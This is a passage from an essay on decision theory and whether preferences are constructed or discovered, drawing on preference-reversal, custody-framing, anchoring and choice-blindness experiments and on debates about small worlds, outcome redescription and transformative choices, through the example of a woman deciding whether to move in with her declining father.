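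A gap in someone's ranking could explain part of the pattern. Suppose a person can value the riskier bet only within a wide range. If she trades only at prices she is sure are good enough, she will ask for the top of the range when selling and offer the bottom when buying. Selling prices should then favour the riskier bet, and buying prices the safer one. Reversals were less common with buying prices, but in half of the cases where people chose the safer bet, they still offered more for the riskier one.

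The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students who had played for money and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could use their answers as a money pump. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows how the money pump would work. The student chose the safer bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but his last price for the riskier bet was 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one he preferred, and then buy the safer one back for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. His answers form a true cycle, unlike Ana's gap between her father and her job.

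An observer would infer one utility function from the prices this student gives and a different one from his choices. The effect is not limited to students. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott doubted that it would persist under proper incentives, but they found it in their own experiments in 1979.

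### Awarding and denying custody to the same parent

In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir published an experiment in which 170 people imagined serving on the jury in a custody case after a messy divorce. One parent had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. The other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but also minor health problems, a lot of work-related travel and an extremely active social life. Half of the participants decided which parent should be awarded custody, and the other half decided which parent should be denied it.

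These are two ways of asking the same thing, so the percentages awarding and denying custody to a given parent should add up to 100. But 64 per cent awarded custody to the mixed parent and 55 per cent denied it, which adds up to 119. Each juror answered only one question, so nobody contradicted himself. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. If 64 per cent of people would award this parent custody and 55 per cent would deny it, at least 19 per cent would do both, depending on which question they were asked.

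Shafir proposed that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject. The mixed parent has more of each.

Larger studies did not replicate this result. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, gave the original custody case to 7,901 people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people online. They found no effect for the custody case. Of the other seven problems, two, both about lotteries, gave the same result as in 1993, two gave the opposite result and three showed no effect.

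Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the descriptions are out of date. They asked people to rate each attribute and found that average working hours, a reasonable rapport and a stable social life, which were neutral when Shafir first tested them, now count in the average parent's favour. They did not find the effect with the original wording either, but they did find it with a new version in which one parent was again neutral and the other mixed. A second version, closer to the original wording, gave a total of 119 per cent with 564 participants.

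| Version and year | Participants | Awarded custody to the mixed parent | Denied custody to the mixed parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 1993 | 170 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Original wording, 2018 | 7,901 | 45.5% | 47.6% | 93% |
| Original wording, 2021 | 1,026 | 54.3% | 47.5% | 102% |
| New wording, 2024 | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

The reply is fair, because Shafir's explanation requires a parent with both strong advantages and strong drawbacks, and Shafir and Cheek preregistered their new tests. But it also narrows the finding to descriptions that researchers have checked for the right balance, and they can't assume that balance in choices they haven't tested.

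Chandrashekar and colleagues favour a different explanation. Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997 that people want more justification for choosing than for rejecting, so any difference between the options matters more when they choose. The share of people who choose a mixed option and the share who reject it should then add up to more than 100 per cent if people find it attractive overall, and less if they don't. In the 2021 data, over 80 per cent of people chose the mixed lottery in the two problems that replicated, and the totals were 113 and 119 per cent. Only 9 per cent voted for a mixed political candidate, and the total was 80 per cent. On both explanations, what people decide depends on whether they are choosing or rejecting.

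Moving in with her father is the mixed option for Ana, because she would gain months with him but lose her career. She may think of the months if her brother asks which life she wants, and of the career if he asks which life she could give up. She knows far more about her father than jurors knew about parents described in five phrases, so the wording may matter less to her. She can check whether it does by asking herself both questions.

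### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether she would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then named the most she would pay for it. The students knew that either answer might determine whether they actually bought something.

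The fifth of the class with the highest digits offered 56 dollars on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered 16, though the digits have nothing to do with what a keyboard is worth. For each product, students with digits above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest. But whatever their digits were, more than 95 per cent of the class valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. The students had little idea of what either product was worth to them in money, even though they agreed on which was worth more.

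Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between 5 and 30 dollars for an average wine and between 10 and 50 for a rare one, and her digits are 25. If she happens to say she would buy the average wine at 25 dollars, she must also say yes to the rare one. When she later names her own prices, she will put both above 25 and the rare wine above the average one. With other digits, she could have named different prices in an equally sensible order, even though her prices look as if they came from a settled scale of values.

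The students may not have known what such products cost in shops. To rule this out, the researchers used something that had no market price and that people could try before valuing it. They had 132 people listen to a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds through headphones. They then asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked another group the same question about 50 cents, and mentioned no figure to a third. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, people who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents, those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40, and those who had been given no figure asked for about 44.

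Later work suggests that arbitrary numbers often matter less than this. In 2012 the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But in an older experiment by Eric Johnson and David Schkade, which Ariely and colleagues cite, asking people whether a lottery was worth more or less than some figure changed the guaranteed sum they then said it was worth.

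The disagreement about lotteries matters to Ana because the gamble method relies on questions about them. Suppose again that her value for moving in while her father declines quickly is indefinite between 0.2 and 0.6, and that moving in is the better act only if this value is above 0.3. If her brother first asks whether she would swap this outcome for a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of her best outcome and otherwise her worst, she might settle on 0.25. If he starts at 80 per cent, she might settle on 0.55. Her later answers would fit whichever number she had given. The calculation would favour keeping her job if that number was 0.25, and moving in if it was 0.55.

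Her brother could start once from a low number and once from a high one. If both attempts ended at about the same number, she would have some reason to trust it.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Ana might instead trust a value because she can explain it. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the face they found more attractive. An independent group had judged the two faces equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. In some trials the experimenter secretly gave participants the photograph they had turned down. Many failed to notice and gave reasons for preferring it. The researchers named this effect choice blindness.

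According to the British Psychological Society, participants explained the switched choices with as much feeling, detail and confidence as the real ones. Johansson told the society that interviews afterwards confirmed that participants hadn't noticed the switch and weren't just too polite to object.

People can fail to notice that their choice has been switched even when the options are harder to confuse than equally attractive faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), people chose between two jams or two teas. The researchers then switched the contents of the containers and asked people to sample their choice again and explain it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

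These experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice without reporting what led to it, since the participants were explaining a choice they had never made. They do not show that people had no preference when they first chose. Someone may prefer cinnamon-apple at the first taste and then fail to notice that she is eating grapefruit. Ana would notice if someone swapped her office for her father's spare room. But if she visited six care homes in a week, she might well end up defending one that she had ranked below another when she visited.

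### Building a preference or finding one

Slovic drew the general conclusion in 1995 that people seldom have a complete ranking in their heads. He argued that when asked what they prefer, they build an answer from whatever considerations the task brings to mind. Setting a price makes them think of the amount they could win, and deciding what to reject makes them think of faults. They may have held these considerations sincerely for a long time. Ana loved her father and took pride in her work before anyone asked her to choose, but on Slovic's view, she may not yet have weighed one against the other.

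In 1996, Plott defended a rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis. He held that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. In an unfamiliar situation, they choose on impulse and their choices look erratic. If they have something at stake, their choices become stable as they choose again and see the results. On this view, people in the experiments are mostly at an early stage of discovering their preferences.

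Some of the evidence fits Plott's view. Six of the students who reversed their preferences corrected an answer after only a little persuasion, as people do when someone points out a mistake. But choices that become stable with practice don't show that a preference was there from the start, because the business students' prices were orderly too. It would help to know whether people with different starting points end up with the same preference. They should if they are discovering it, but if they are building it, the starting point may permanently affect their choices.

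The experiments on the scream come close to such a test. Participants named a price nine times, and whenever the computer's offer exceeded their price, they heard the sound again and received the offer. Ariely and colleagues report that this experience did not reduce the effect of the first number. In the third betting experiment, participants had three attempts with money at stake, and most still reversed their preferences. Plott could answer that a few trials in one sitting are too little practice, especially when nothing happens to people who answer badly, whereas someone who kept overpaying in a real market would notice.

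In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson objected to Slovic's conclusion on different grounds. He argued that people have inherent preferences, which do not depend on how a choice is framed and may stay inactive until the person encounters the right object. For example, someone may already be disposed to love a food before she first tastes it, so she does not construct the liking when she tries it. Simonson thought researchers had exaggerated the role of construction by studying choices in which small changes of context were likely to matter.

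Many of the experiments use closely matched options. Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average payouts of their bets, Johansson and Hall used equally attractive faces, and Shafir needed one parent whose strengths and weaknesses roughly balanced. Such designs are good for revealing that wording influences choices, but poor for showing how often it decides them. Nearly everyone ranked the keyboard above the trackball, which suggests that many comparisons are unaffected by wording. But close matching doesn't explain everything, because the bettors contradicted choices they had felt strongly about, and another experiment used grapefruit and cinnamon, which most people can tell apart.

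The three views differ in what they imply for someone who will choose only once. If Slovic is right, Ana's decision may depend on whether she talks first to her manager or to her father's nurse, and she has no existing ranking that either conversation could help her discover. If Plott is right, one of those conversations may lead her away from what she really prefers, and she would never get the practice that could have corrected the mistake. If Simonson is right and she has a strong disposition to find caring for her father rewarding, or exhausting, the order of the conversations should matter little, and living with him for a month should bring it out.

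Ana can partly test Simonson's view by putting the question to herself in several ways over several weeks. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to the human ratings used to train AI models, and likewise treats answers that stay the same over time and across wordings as better evidence of a genuine preference. If Ana's answers vary, she learns that no strong disposition settles the matter, but she cannot tell whether Slovic or Plott is right about her. They disagree about what she would have come to prefer after making the same choice many times, and she cannot repeat this choice about her father.

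### Three claims about constructed values

People who cite these experiments often fail to distinguish three claims: that people's answers depend on how the question is asked, that people have not formed a value before they answer, and that forming a value while choosing is a rational way to decide.

The experiments give good support to the claim that people form preferences when they choose, at least for gambles and prices. The evidence is strongest for preference reversals, which researchers have found with imaginary and real bets, and among gamblers in a casino. It is weaker for custody decisions, where the effect has changed direction and returned only with new descriptions, and for the influence of arbitrary numbers, which seems to vary a great deal.

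The second claim does not follow from the first. A man has a definite weight even if two faulty scales give different readings. A student might really prefer the safer bet but price the riskier one too high, because he starts from the prize and adjusts too little. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of pricing is compatible with this explanation. It would be easier to believe if there were an independent reason to trust choices over prices, but the custody case suggests that choices are biased too.

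The evidence that people lack a settled value is strongest when the question demands a precise answer. If an irrelevant number can triple what someone offers for a keyboard, she probably did not have an exact price in mind. But she ranked the keyboard above the trackball all along, so she did have some values. Ana may be in the same position. She is sure that sharing her father's last lucid months is better than missing them, however the question is worded. But her decision depends on how much better it is, and the experiments give most reason to doubt that people have settled answers to questions of that kind.

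None of the experiments supports the third claim. When a value depends on the digits of a social security number, constructing values looks like a poor method. Lichtenstein and Slovic say that reversals need not be irrational, because a rough method of pricing saves effort and may lead to results not much worse than the best available. This is a sensible defence of shortcuts, but it assumes that there is a best result. With bets, the average payout can serve as a rough standard. If Ana has no prior value for her father's last months, there is no best result for her to approximate, so a defence of working out values case by case needs a different argument.

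## Deciding which outcomes to evaluate

Ana had to choose which outcomes to list in her table before she could assign numbers to them. Her four outcomes mentioned her career, her father's decline and the time they would share, but not whether he wants her in the house, what her brother would do if she moved in, or how she would live after her father's death with no job to go back to. Leaving something out amounts to judging that it doesn't matter or that it counts equally for both options. If Ana has not settled what she values, she may not have settled which outcomes to list either.

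Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, describes Savage's states as answers to a decision-maker's questions about the world, and outcomes as answers to her questions about what can happen to her. Someone choosing clothes for tomorrow may ask only whether it will rain, or may ask about every degree of temperature. Savage's theory works with either set of questions but has no rule for which questions to ask.

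### Small worlds

Savage compared two proverbs. To look before you leap is to plan for every contingency in advance, while to cross bridges when you come to them is to leave later choices until they arise. His theory formalises the first proverb, but he knew that nobody could follow it fully. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son Sam quotes his father's remark that people could not even plan a picnic or play chess that way. Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. In a large world, some choices cannot be settled before they arise.

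Savage used the term "grand world" for the complete description of everything relevant. An outcome in the grand world would include the answer to every question Ana could ask about what might happen to her. Kim argues that rationality cannot require her to evaluate such outcomes, because people are only obliged to do what they can, and nobody can compare descriptions too long to take in.

An outcome in a small world is therefore a gamble over more detailed outcomes. Savage (1972), in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, imagines a man choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his money. Each choice seems to have a certain outcome, but how much he enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday he hopes for.

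Suppose Ana finds a care home for her father near her flat, which would let her keep her job. She assigns a utility of 0.6 to his living there and 0.5 to her moving in with him, so she prefers the care home. Then she asks what would happen after he arrived.

| How Ana describes the care home | Expected utility | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| He lives in a care home (0.6) | 0.6 | Care home |
| He settles (0.7) or withdraws (0.1), equally likely | 0.4 | Moving in |
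| As above, but if he withdraws, he is equally likely to brighten after some weeks (0.6) or never (0.1) | 0.525 | Care home |

No fact about the care home changed between the rows. Ana's first number should have been the average of her values for the more detailed outcomes, but she had not yet thought about those outcomes. Her value for his withdrawing had the same fault. An agent whose numbers already averaged everything that might follow would never reverse her verdict when she added detail, but she would need the grand world to calculate those numbers. Ana has also examined only one of her options in detail. Living together could turn out tender, or she could be exhausted and short-tempered by the spring. If she adds detail only to the care home, she may stop at whichever row gives the answer she likes.

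Some splits should make no difference. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) describes an investor who considers three economic scenarios and has no idea how likely each one is. If he weights them equally, one stock has the best average payoff, 41 against 40.3 for the runner-up. He then splits the first scenario into one with life on Mars and one without. With four equal weights, the runner-up averages 42.5 and the former winner 36.25, so he changes his investment even though life on Mars doesn't affect the payoffs. Using probabilities prevents this, since the two halves of a scenario share its original probability. Ana divided the probabilities correctly, but her choice reversed because her values for the parts did not average to her value for the whole.

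Savage also found that a small world could distort probabilities undetected. Suppose Ana thinks her father has a 40 per cent chance of a slow decline and a 60 per cent chance of a quick one, and an observer tries to infer these probabilities from her preferences between bets. The prize is a holiday with her father, which is worth 3 to her if he is declining slowly and 1 if he is declining quickly. A ticket that wins if the decline is slow is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to her, and one that wins if it is quick is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. An observer who assumes the holiday has the same value in both cases will conclude that she thinks a slow decline twice as likely as a quick one. If the value of every prize varied in this way, her preferences would satisfy all the axioms and the observer would never discover the mistake. Savage thought the danger remote, but he was cautious because he could not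 find a workable test for it.

### When to stop dividing outcomes

The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility if gathering it has no drawbacks. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a corresponding theorem about refining one's values, and argues that refinement can sometimes dissolve an apparent dilemma between incommensurable values. Ana might find, when she divides up "career given up", that she would mainly miss two colleagues and a salary. But reasoning like Good's relies on the assumption that her present number is the average of the numbers she might reach, and that assumption failed in the care home case. Taking time to think also has a drawback when her father is alone at night.

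There are also things Ana cannot divide. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, identifies cases in which an agent cannot assign a unique consequence to each state. In other cases it identifies, her list of states is incomplete, so something unforeseen can happen. Ana could face both. A doctor who knew exactly how the disease would progress still couldn't tell her what living together would be like. And it may never occur to her that her father could fall in love with another resident of the care home.

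Kim thinks that people decide which outcomes to evaluate by adopting a goal for the decision at hand. If Ana's goal is that her father should never be frightened at night, then the number of staff on duty at three in the morning belongs on her list and the sale of his house does not. On Kim's account, Ana has stable background attitudes, but for each problem she constructs the beliefs, desires and preferences she deliberates with. This is a believable description of how people make lists, but it means that Ana must choose among her goals before she can evaluate anything, and a different goal might have led to a list that favoured the other option.

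### Comparing a decision with a game of chance

Because people construct their small worlds, Shafer concluded that an expected-utility analysis is merely an argument that compares a decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The gambler knows the odds, the prizes and what each prize is worth to him, and he cares about nothing else in the game.

If Ana were choosing between two sleeping pills for her father, with known rates of side effects, she would be in nearly the same position as the gambler. In deciding whether to move in, she doesn't know the odds, she drew up the list of outcomes herself, and she cares how they come about. The comparison may still help her, for instance by showing her that she has hardly thought about a slow decline. But in Shafer's view it can fail to convince, and another argument may be more convincing. If she once promised her mother to look after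 him, that promise might be a better guide than the table.

The people Shafer was answering regarded violations of Savage's axioms as mistakes, like errors in long division. Savage had treated one of his own choices that way. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two pairs of gambles that can lead people to violate independence. In Savage's version, the first choice is between half a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of half a million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of half a million and a 10 per cent chance of 2.5 million. Savage preferred the certain sum in the first and the chance of 2.5 million in the second.

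He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he chose, and his choice over the other 11 was the same in both pairs. He changed his second preference and concluded that he had corrected an error.

On a constructive reading, Savage found a new argument and formed a new preference because of it. Calling the old preference an error assumes that he already had a correct preference that the old one failed to match. Shafer replied that Savage's case for the axioms relies on factual assumptions of this kind. The argument from tickets may still be good enough to persuade anyone who cares only about money. But someone who would torment himself for years over giving up a certain fortune has a reason to resist it, because for him the eleven tickets do not offer the same choice in both cases.

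A later objection applies to any view that gives expected utility a lesser role because it needs a small world. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) accuses supporters of a rival theory, which holds that people decide by using convincing narratives, of applying a double standard. They fault probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world but praise their own theory for how it handles small worlds. The argument from Ana's promise is open to the same complaint, because it considers one feature of her situation and ignores the rest. In a similar exchange, *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, describes the Bayesian approach as one imperfect method among many, and the blog post *all statistical conclusions require assumptions* (2019) replies with the claim in its title.

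Shafer can accept that other arguments face this difficulty too, because he claims only that expected utility has no special authority over them. Ana would still need a way to tell which of two arguments is more cogent, and Shafer offers one. According to Denœux, he wrote a constructive decision theory in the early 1980s, unpublished for decades, that uses goals instead of utilities. Ana might find it easier to say that she wants her father to be safe and to see her often than to score every life he could lead. But when those goals conflict, she still has to decide how much each one matters.

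### Plans in the agent's own words

Ana tells her brother that she will keep her job as long as their father knows her, and otherwise move in. She doesn't describe this plan in terms of states and outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, take plans like this as the basic objects of choice. They treat each plan as a computer program of the form "if t then a, else b", where t is a statement about the world, called a test, and a and b are actions or further programs.

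They start only from the agent's ranking of these programs. They prove that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, there are states, outcomes, a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one program to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The states and outcomes are therefore derived from her preferences, as the probabilities and utilities already were in Savage's theory. They also allow incomplete preferences, because they think it absurd to assume that people facing complex problems could rank every alternative.

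Suppose Ana ranks four plans, in the order below, only by whether her father knows her at Christmas. Each number is the probability of a situation multiplied by the utility of what she does in it.

| Plan | If he knows her | If he doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the job if he knows her, otherwise move in | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Keep the job | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Move in | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
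| Move in if he knows her, otherwise keep the job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Blume and his co-authors replace independence with an axiom called cancellation. Taken together, the top and bottom plans prescribe the same actions in each situation as the two in the middle. So if Ana prefers the top plan over keeping the job, cancellation requires her to prefer moving in over the bottom plan.

Her ranking fits a 50 per cent chance that he will know her if keeping the job has a utility of 3 when he knows her and 0 when he doesn't, and moving in has a utility of 1 either way. It fits a 75 per cent chance equally well if keeping the job has a utility of 2 when he knows her and 0 when he doesn't, and moving in has a utility of two thirds when he knows her and 2 when he doesn't. Blume and colleagues accept that many representations fit the same ranking, and see this as a reason not to identify rationality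 with an experimenter's own view of the problem.

The newer framework works with sentences, so it can also represent framing, in which the wording of a choice affects what someone chooses. A neurologist might treat "he no longer knows her name" and "he no longer knows her" as descriptions of one event. Ana might not, and she could rank plans differently depending on which sentence they contained. This would be inconsistent in Savage's framework if the event was the same. In the newer framework, the states derived from her ranking can distinguish the two sentences, unless she takes it as known that each is true whenever the other is.

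This means Ana doesn't have to list her outcomes, but it starts from a ranking of plans, so it cannot help her form one. She has also chosen the tests herself, so if she never thinks to ask whether her father is frightened at night, none of her plans will depend on the answer.

### One treat and two children

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother with two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she cannot divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Most parents would understand her preference. Yet if each child's getting the treat has a utility of 1, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving it to either child directly. Even if the two utilities differed, their average could not exceed both.

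Her preferences violate independence. In Savage's version of the axiom, if two acts have the same result in some state, that shared result must not affect which act she prefers.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Abigail | Benjamin |
| Give it to Abigail | Abigail | Abigail |
| Give it to Benjamin | Benjamin | Benjamin |
| Toss with the sides reversed | Benjamin | Abigail |

The toss and the gift to Abigail have the same result on heads, and the mother prefers the toss. If Benjamin replaces Abigail under heads in both rows, the toss becomes the gift to Benjamin, and the gift to Abigail becomes the reversed toss. Independence then requires the mother to prefer the gift to Benjamin over the reversed toss, but she prefers either toss to either gift. She also violates cancellation, because the two tosses together distribute the treat exactly as the two gifts do.

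The usual fix is to describe the outcomes more fully. Abigail getting the treat through a fair coin toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. If fairness adds 0.2, the toss is worth 1.2, while giving the treat directly to either child is worth 1. Tossing the coin and giving Abigail the treat directly no longer have the same outcome if the coin lands heads, so the axiom no longer applies to them.

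The fuller description also explains the next part of Machina's story. After Abigail wins, Benjamin asks for another toss because their mother has said she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. Their mother refuses because he has already had a fair chance. Machina used the case to argue that people who violate independence need not abandon their own plans, since they can let a risk they have already run affect what they do now. Someone who redescribes the outcome reaches the same verdict while keeping the axiom, because Abigail's win after a fair toss is worth 1.2 and taking it back would be unfair to her.

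Savage's theory makes this repair awkward. It requires the mother to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, including one on which Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss whether the coin lands heads or tails. This is impossible, because a toss that gives Abigail the treat either way is not fair. Kim quotes Savage's admission that his theory involves make-believe about unavailable acts, and that making believe to the required extent is extremely hard. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem because, in its simplest form, an outcome is an act together with a state, so the impossible toss never arises.

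### Limits on redescription

If the mother may redescribe her outcomes, so may anyone whose preferences break an axiom. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome gives the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, which frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, where sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home instead would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which disappears if staying at home after turning down mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

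Maurice has a reason to distinguish those evenings at home, since only one of them is cowardly. But people could draw such distinctions without a good reason. If every outcome includes a note of what the person turned down to get it, no outcome appears in two choices, and no two choices can conflict. Someone who kept losing money to a money pump could insist that he was getting what he wanted each time. Blume and colleagues cite Grabiszewski's (2016) result that, in a finite problem, a person's preferences will fit expected utility under some choice of states and outcomes if they are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition. Independence therefore rules out very little until someone fixes the states and outcomes.

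Broome lets us treat two outcomes as distinct only if the difference between them could justify preferring one. Whether a coin toss was fair is such a difference, but which hand tossed the coin is not, unless something unusual depends on it.

José Luis Bermúdez finds this circular, as Buchak (2009) explains in a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*. Decision theory was supposed to assess whether the mother's preferences are rational. But to apply it under Broome's principle, we must first know whether it is rational to prefer a treat won by a fair toss to one given outright. That is already a question about which preferences are rational, so we need the theory we were trying to complete.

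Bermúdez considers two alternatives. The first is to count materially equivalent options as the same however people describe them. This makes the typical preferences in a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman inconsistent. The experiment described a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone, but preferred a one-third chance of losing nobody to losing 400 for certain, though the two choices were the same. However, a theory that allows only one description of each option cannot explain why people chose as they did. The second alternative, due to Frederic Schick, lets a person value one outcome differently under different understandings of it. In Schick's example, a surgeon operating on a murderer values "the patient lives" more than "the murderer lives". This explains behaviour well, but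 it offers no way to criticise how a person understands an outcome.

Bermúdez concludes that no version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain action all at once, and that none can do even one of these jobs. Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but doubts the second. She suggests that a theory could assess how someone set up a decision problem without helping them set it up.

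The circle is less damaging if people have reasons for a preference that do not come from the axioms. The mother can explain why a toss is fair, and Benjamin can understand her without knowing any decision theory. We can then use her explanation to apply Broome's principle. But the explanation must come first, and it settles the main question, which is whether fairness between her children is a good reason to prefer the toss. After that, expected utility only confirms that her preferences are consistent.

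Ana has to make such judgements about her own outcomes. If her resentment at her brother's refusal to help is reasonable, then moving in after he has refused is a different outcome from moving in after they have agreed on it. To find out whether her resentment is reasonable, she has to think about what her brother owes their father.

### Writing the meaning of an act into its outcome

Wolfgang Schwarz would let Ana include such things. In *Localism in decision theory*, he criticises the view that outcomes may include only certain features, such as money or well-being, and not the act that produced them or the alternatives available at the time. He was answering Lara Buchak, who objects in *Risk and Rationality* that, without such a restriction, someone can find utilities and probabilities to fit any choices.

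Schwarz accepts that the theory then places no limits on behaviour considered alone. But it still constrains preferences and determines what someone with given beliefs and desires should choose. Anyone who wants to exclude strange desires can exclude them directly. As Schwarz points out, the restriction would permit a basic desire to own either 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, but rule out a basic desire for fairness or integrity.

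This is a good defence of the theory for people who already know what they desire. It also accommodates two daughters who visit equally often, one from love and the other to protect an inheritance. Anderson's theory distinguishes them by what their visits express, but their outcomes can also differ because their reasons for visiting do. If Ana doesn't yet know how much such differences matter to her, though, being free to include them gives her more cells to fill without helping her fill them.

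Robert Nozick proposed counting the meaning of an act separately. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he described how an act can stand for something else, so that a person values the act partly as she values what it stands for. He called this symbolic utility. Suppose Ana's father no longer knows her and takes no comfort from her visits. A visit may still stand, for her, for not abandoning him. Nozick scored an act A as

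DV(A) = W₁ × CEU(A) + W₂ × EEU(A) + W₃ × SU(A),

where CEU is the expected utility of what the act would cause, EEU the expected utility of what it would be evidence for, SU its symbolic utility, and the Ws are weights. On the first term, Ana's visit might score nothing. On the second it might score a little, if going today is a sign that she will also be patient with him next year. The third could still be large enough to send her to the car.

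Symbolic utility is kept separate because it need not follow the expected-utility formula. If Ana moves in with her father, she may show him that he matters more to her than her work. Tossing a coin to decide would give her an even chance of moving in, but it would not express half as much devotion. The toss might hurt him more than a plain refusal. The mother in Machina's example tosses a coin because it shows equal regard for her children, whereas the same toss would show Ana's father that Ana could not be bothered to choose, so no general rule about what a coin toss adds to an outcome would suit both families.

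Schwarz could put this difference into the outcomes as well, by giving a low utility to "Ana moves in because a coin landed heads". That is coherent, but it undermines the method for measuring utilities, which requires Ana to imagine getting an outcome for certain or winning it in a gamble. No lottery could award the outcome "cared for by a daughter who freely gave up her job for him", because if a lottery decided the matter, she would not have given up her job freely. A realist about utilities can reply that Ana's desire for this outcome has some strength even if no gamble could reveal it, but Ana would then have to judge that strength by introspection alone.

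The meaning of moving in may also depend on how Ana decides. Suppose she adds 0.2 to every outcome in which she acts out of loyalty, and this gives moving in the highest total. If she then moves in because of the total, it is doubtful that she is acting out of loyalty and that the 0.2 should count. She can avoid this by deciding on other grounds and using the table only as a check, but those grounds would then have to settle what she should do.

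The meaning of Ana's arrival also depends partly on her father, who might take it as love or as a sign that the family thinks he can no longer cope. Perhaps neither of them knows yet. If she tells him that she wants to hear his stories again while he can still tell them, he may come to see her arrival as love, and so may she. Ana could then include that meaning in her description of the outcome and try to give it a number, but she could not have done so before they talked.

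## Deciding which of one's own selves should judge

Suppose Ana has talked with her father, finished her list of outcomes and scored her options as well as she can. Staying in her city and keeping her job scores 6, and moving in with him scores 4. But she has watched a friend give up work to care for a parent and gradually lose interest in her old career, and Ana expects to change too. She thinks that if she moved, she would soon rate living with her father at 9, and that if she stayed, she would grow more attached to her work and rate staying at 7. All these scores are definite, but she doesn't know which to use.

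Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls such choices big decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory with Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or outer space. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates the smaller decisions with a trip to the grocery store. Someone writing a shopping list makes medium decisions, because she can weigh one item against another. When she takes one of many identical boxes of corn flakes off the shelf, she makes a small decision, and deliberating over it would be a mistake.

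Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for making a big decision, one that changes the person who makes it, is made knowingly, cannot be undone, and leaves her thinking about the life she turned down. In the mid-1980s, *Opting* was already contrasting this with converting and drifting. Ana would drift if she extended each visit by a few days until she had no job to go back to.

Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends became boring once they had them. He finally had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. Before having the child, he did not want a boring person's preferences, but afterwards he approved of having them. In *Big Decisions* she asks how anyone could judge whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf.

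### What one cannot imagine beforehand

L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, identifies two difficulties in deciding whether to have a first child. People cannot know beforehand what having a child is like, and having one may change what they value. Either difficulty can arise without the other. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know what it tastes like, but tasting it is unlikely to change her values. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between police work and a conservation job. She has a good idea of what both jobs are like, but she expects police work to make her value conformity more.

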